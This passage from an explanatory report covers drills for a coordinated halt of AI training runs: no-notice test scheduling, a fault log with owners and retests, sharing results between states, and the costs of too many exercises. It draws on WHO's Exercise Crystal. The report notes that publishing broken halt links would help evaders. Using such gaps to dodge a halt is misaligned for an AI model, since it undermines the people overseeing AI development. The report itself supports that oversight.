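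A no-notice test loses some of its value if staff can guess the date. If the control team tests exactly once a month, a duty officer who has had a test on the 4th can relax until the 1st. A lottery that gives every day a 1 in 30 chance would prevent this but leave longer gaps between tests. About 13% of the gaps would exceed 60 days, and a link that breaks every two years would be broken about 4% of the time instead of 2%. A reasonable mix would be a fixed monthly test of the equipment and about four tests of the staff a year on random dates, including nights and holidays.

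### Keeping track of repairs

Repeated tests do not fix problems by themselves. Yearly tests in Exercise Crystal evidently did not keep participants' phone numbers working. Organizers reached 57% of participants by phone in 2008, 87% in 2017 and 60% in 2024, though these rates are not strictly comparable because the group has grown since the first exercise.

The after-action report lists an owner and a deadline for each correction, and a halt program should also retest each fault. The faults in this invented log come from the earlier examples.

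| Fault | Owner | Deadline | Until then | Retest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B's night staff can't reach the codes | head of the duty office | March 1 | a day officer stays on call | a message at 3 a.m. | repaired, awaiting retest |
| only one person at Birch can accept an order, and he was on a plane | Birch's chief operating officer | March 15 | a deputy has written authority | an order while he is traveling | closed |
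| State E's law does not cover training | minister of justice | draft bill by June 30 | companies promise to pause voluntarily | a mock hearing under the new law | open |

The owner should be one person with the power and budget to make the repair. It should be the head of State B's duty office, for example, rather than "State B", because missing a deadline can affect that person's career. If an owner leaves, the successor inherits the fault and the deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the control team should notify a minister whom each state has named in advance.

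Only the control team should close a fault, and only after a retest under the conditions that caused it. If the night staff could not open the safe, for example, a test message sent at noon would not show whether they now can. A single pass may also be luck, since an unrepaired link that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one retest but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

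States also have to decide who sees the log. After its 2025 exercise in South-East Asia, WHO prepared a general report, and confidential feedback for the countries that asked for it. Governments in a halt program need to share more than that with each other, since each relies on the others' links. But a public list of broken links would help anyone trying to evade a halt. The states could share the full log among themselves and publish only the number of open faults, their ages and how many had passed their deadlines.

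### The case for fewer exercises

Exercises compete with other work for time, money and people, according to WHO's manual. The offices under most pressure may drop out first. Only 14 of 37 invited countries and areas took part in Exercise Crystal in 2019, when measles outbreaks kept at least five away. There was no exercise in 2009, when a flu pandemic kept the same offices busy with real messages. A halt program could let a company skip an exercise if a recent incident had tested the same step and left good records. For example, OpenAI's engineers were carrying out a real pause in August 2026, so they had little to gain from practicing one then.

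Too many drills can also make people careless. A duty officer who has answered 24 drills and no real orders may assume the 25th message is a drill too. Shorter tests and a rotating list of companies would reduce the burden more safely than long gaps between drills. Observers should watch for slower replies and more junior ministry staff with each round, because both suggest the program is too demanding.

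Large exercises also carry political risks. Opponents of a halt could cite an exercise as proof that the government plans to stop AI development or, if it failed, as proof that a halt can't work. A listed company's share price might fall on news of a pause, even a practice one. These risks are good reasons to hold only one or two large exercises a year and to announce them, since a secret exercise that leaked would look much worse. There is less reason to cut the monthly messages, because hardly anyone outside the duty offices will notice them.

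A busy program can also give false assurance, since it could report 22 successful communications tests without having shown that anyone can stop a training run. But a clean record does not justify testing much less often. If three contact points pass every monthly test for a year, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about one break per contact point per year. At that rate, with quarterly tests, each contact point would be broken about 12% of the time.

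If money is short, the combined exercise is the obvious place to save, because it takes 43% of participants' time in the calendar, compared with 7% for all the communications tests. Holding it every two years instead of every year would save a lot, but it is the only exercise that tests every handover at once.

Slow repairs are the best reason to hold fewer exercises. Suppose that each exercise reveals ten new faults and the states repair six before the next one. When the fifth exercise begins, 16 known faults will remain unrepaired, and observers will spend much of their time recording failures that everyone expected. The states should then postpone the next large exercise and use the time for repairs.
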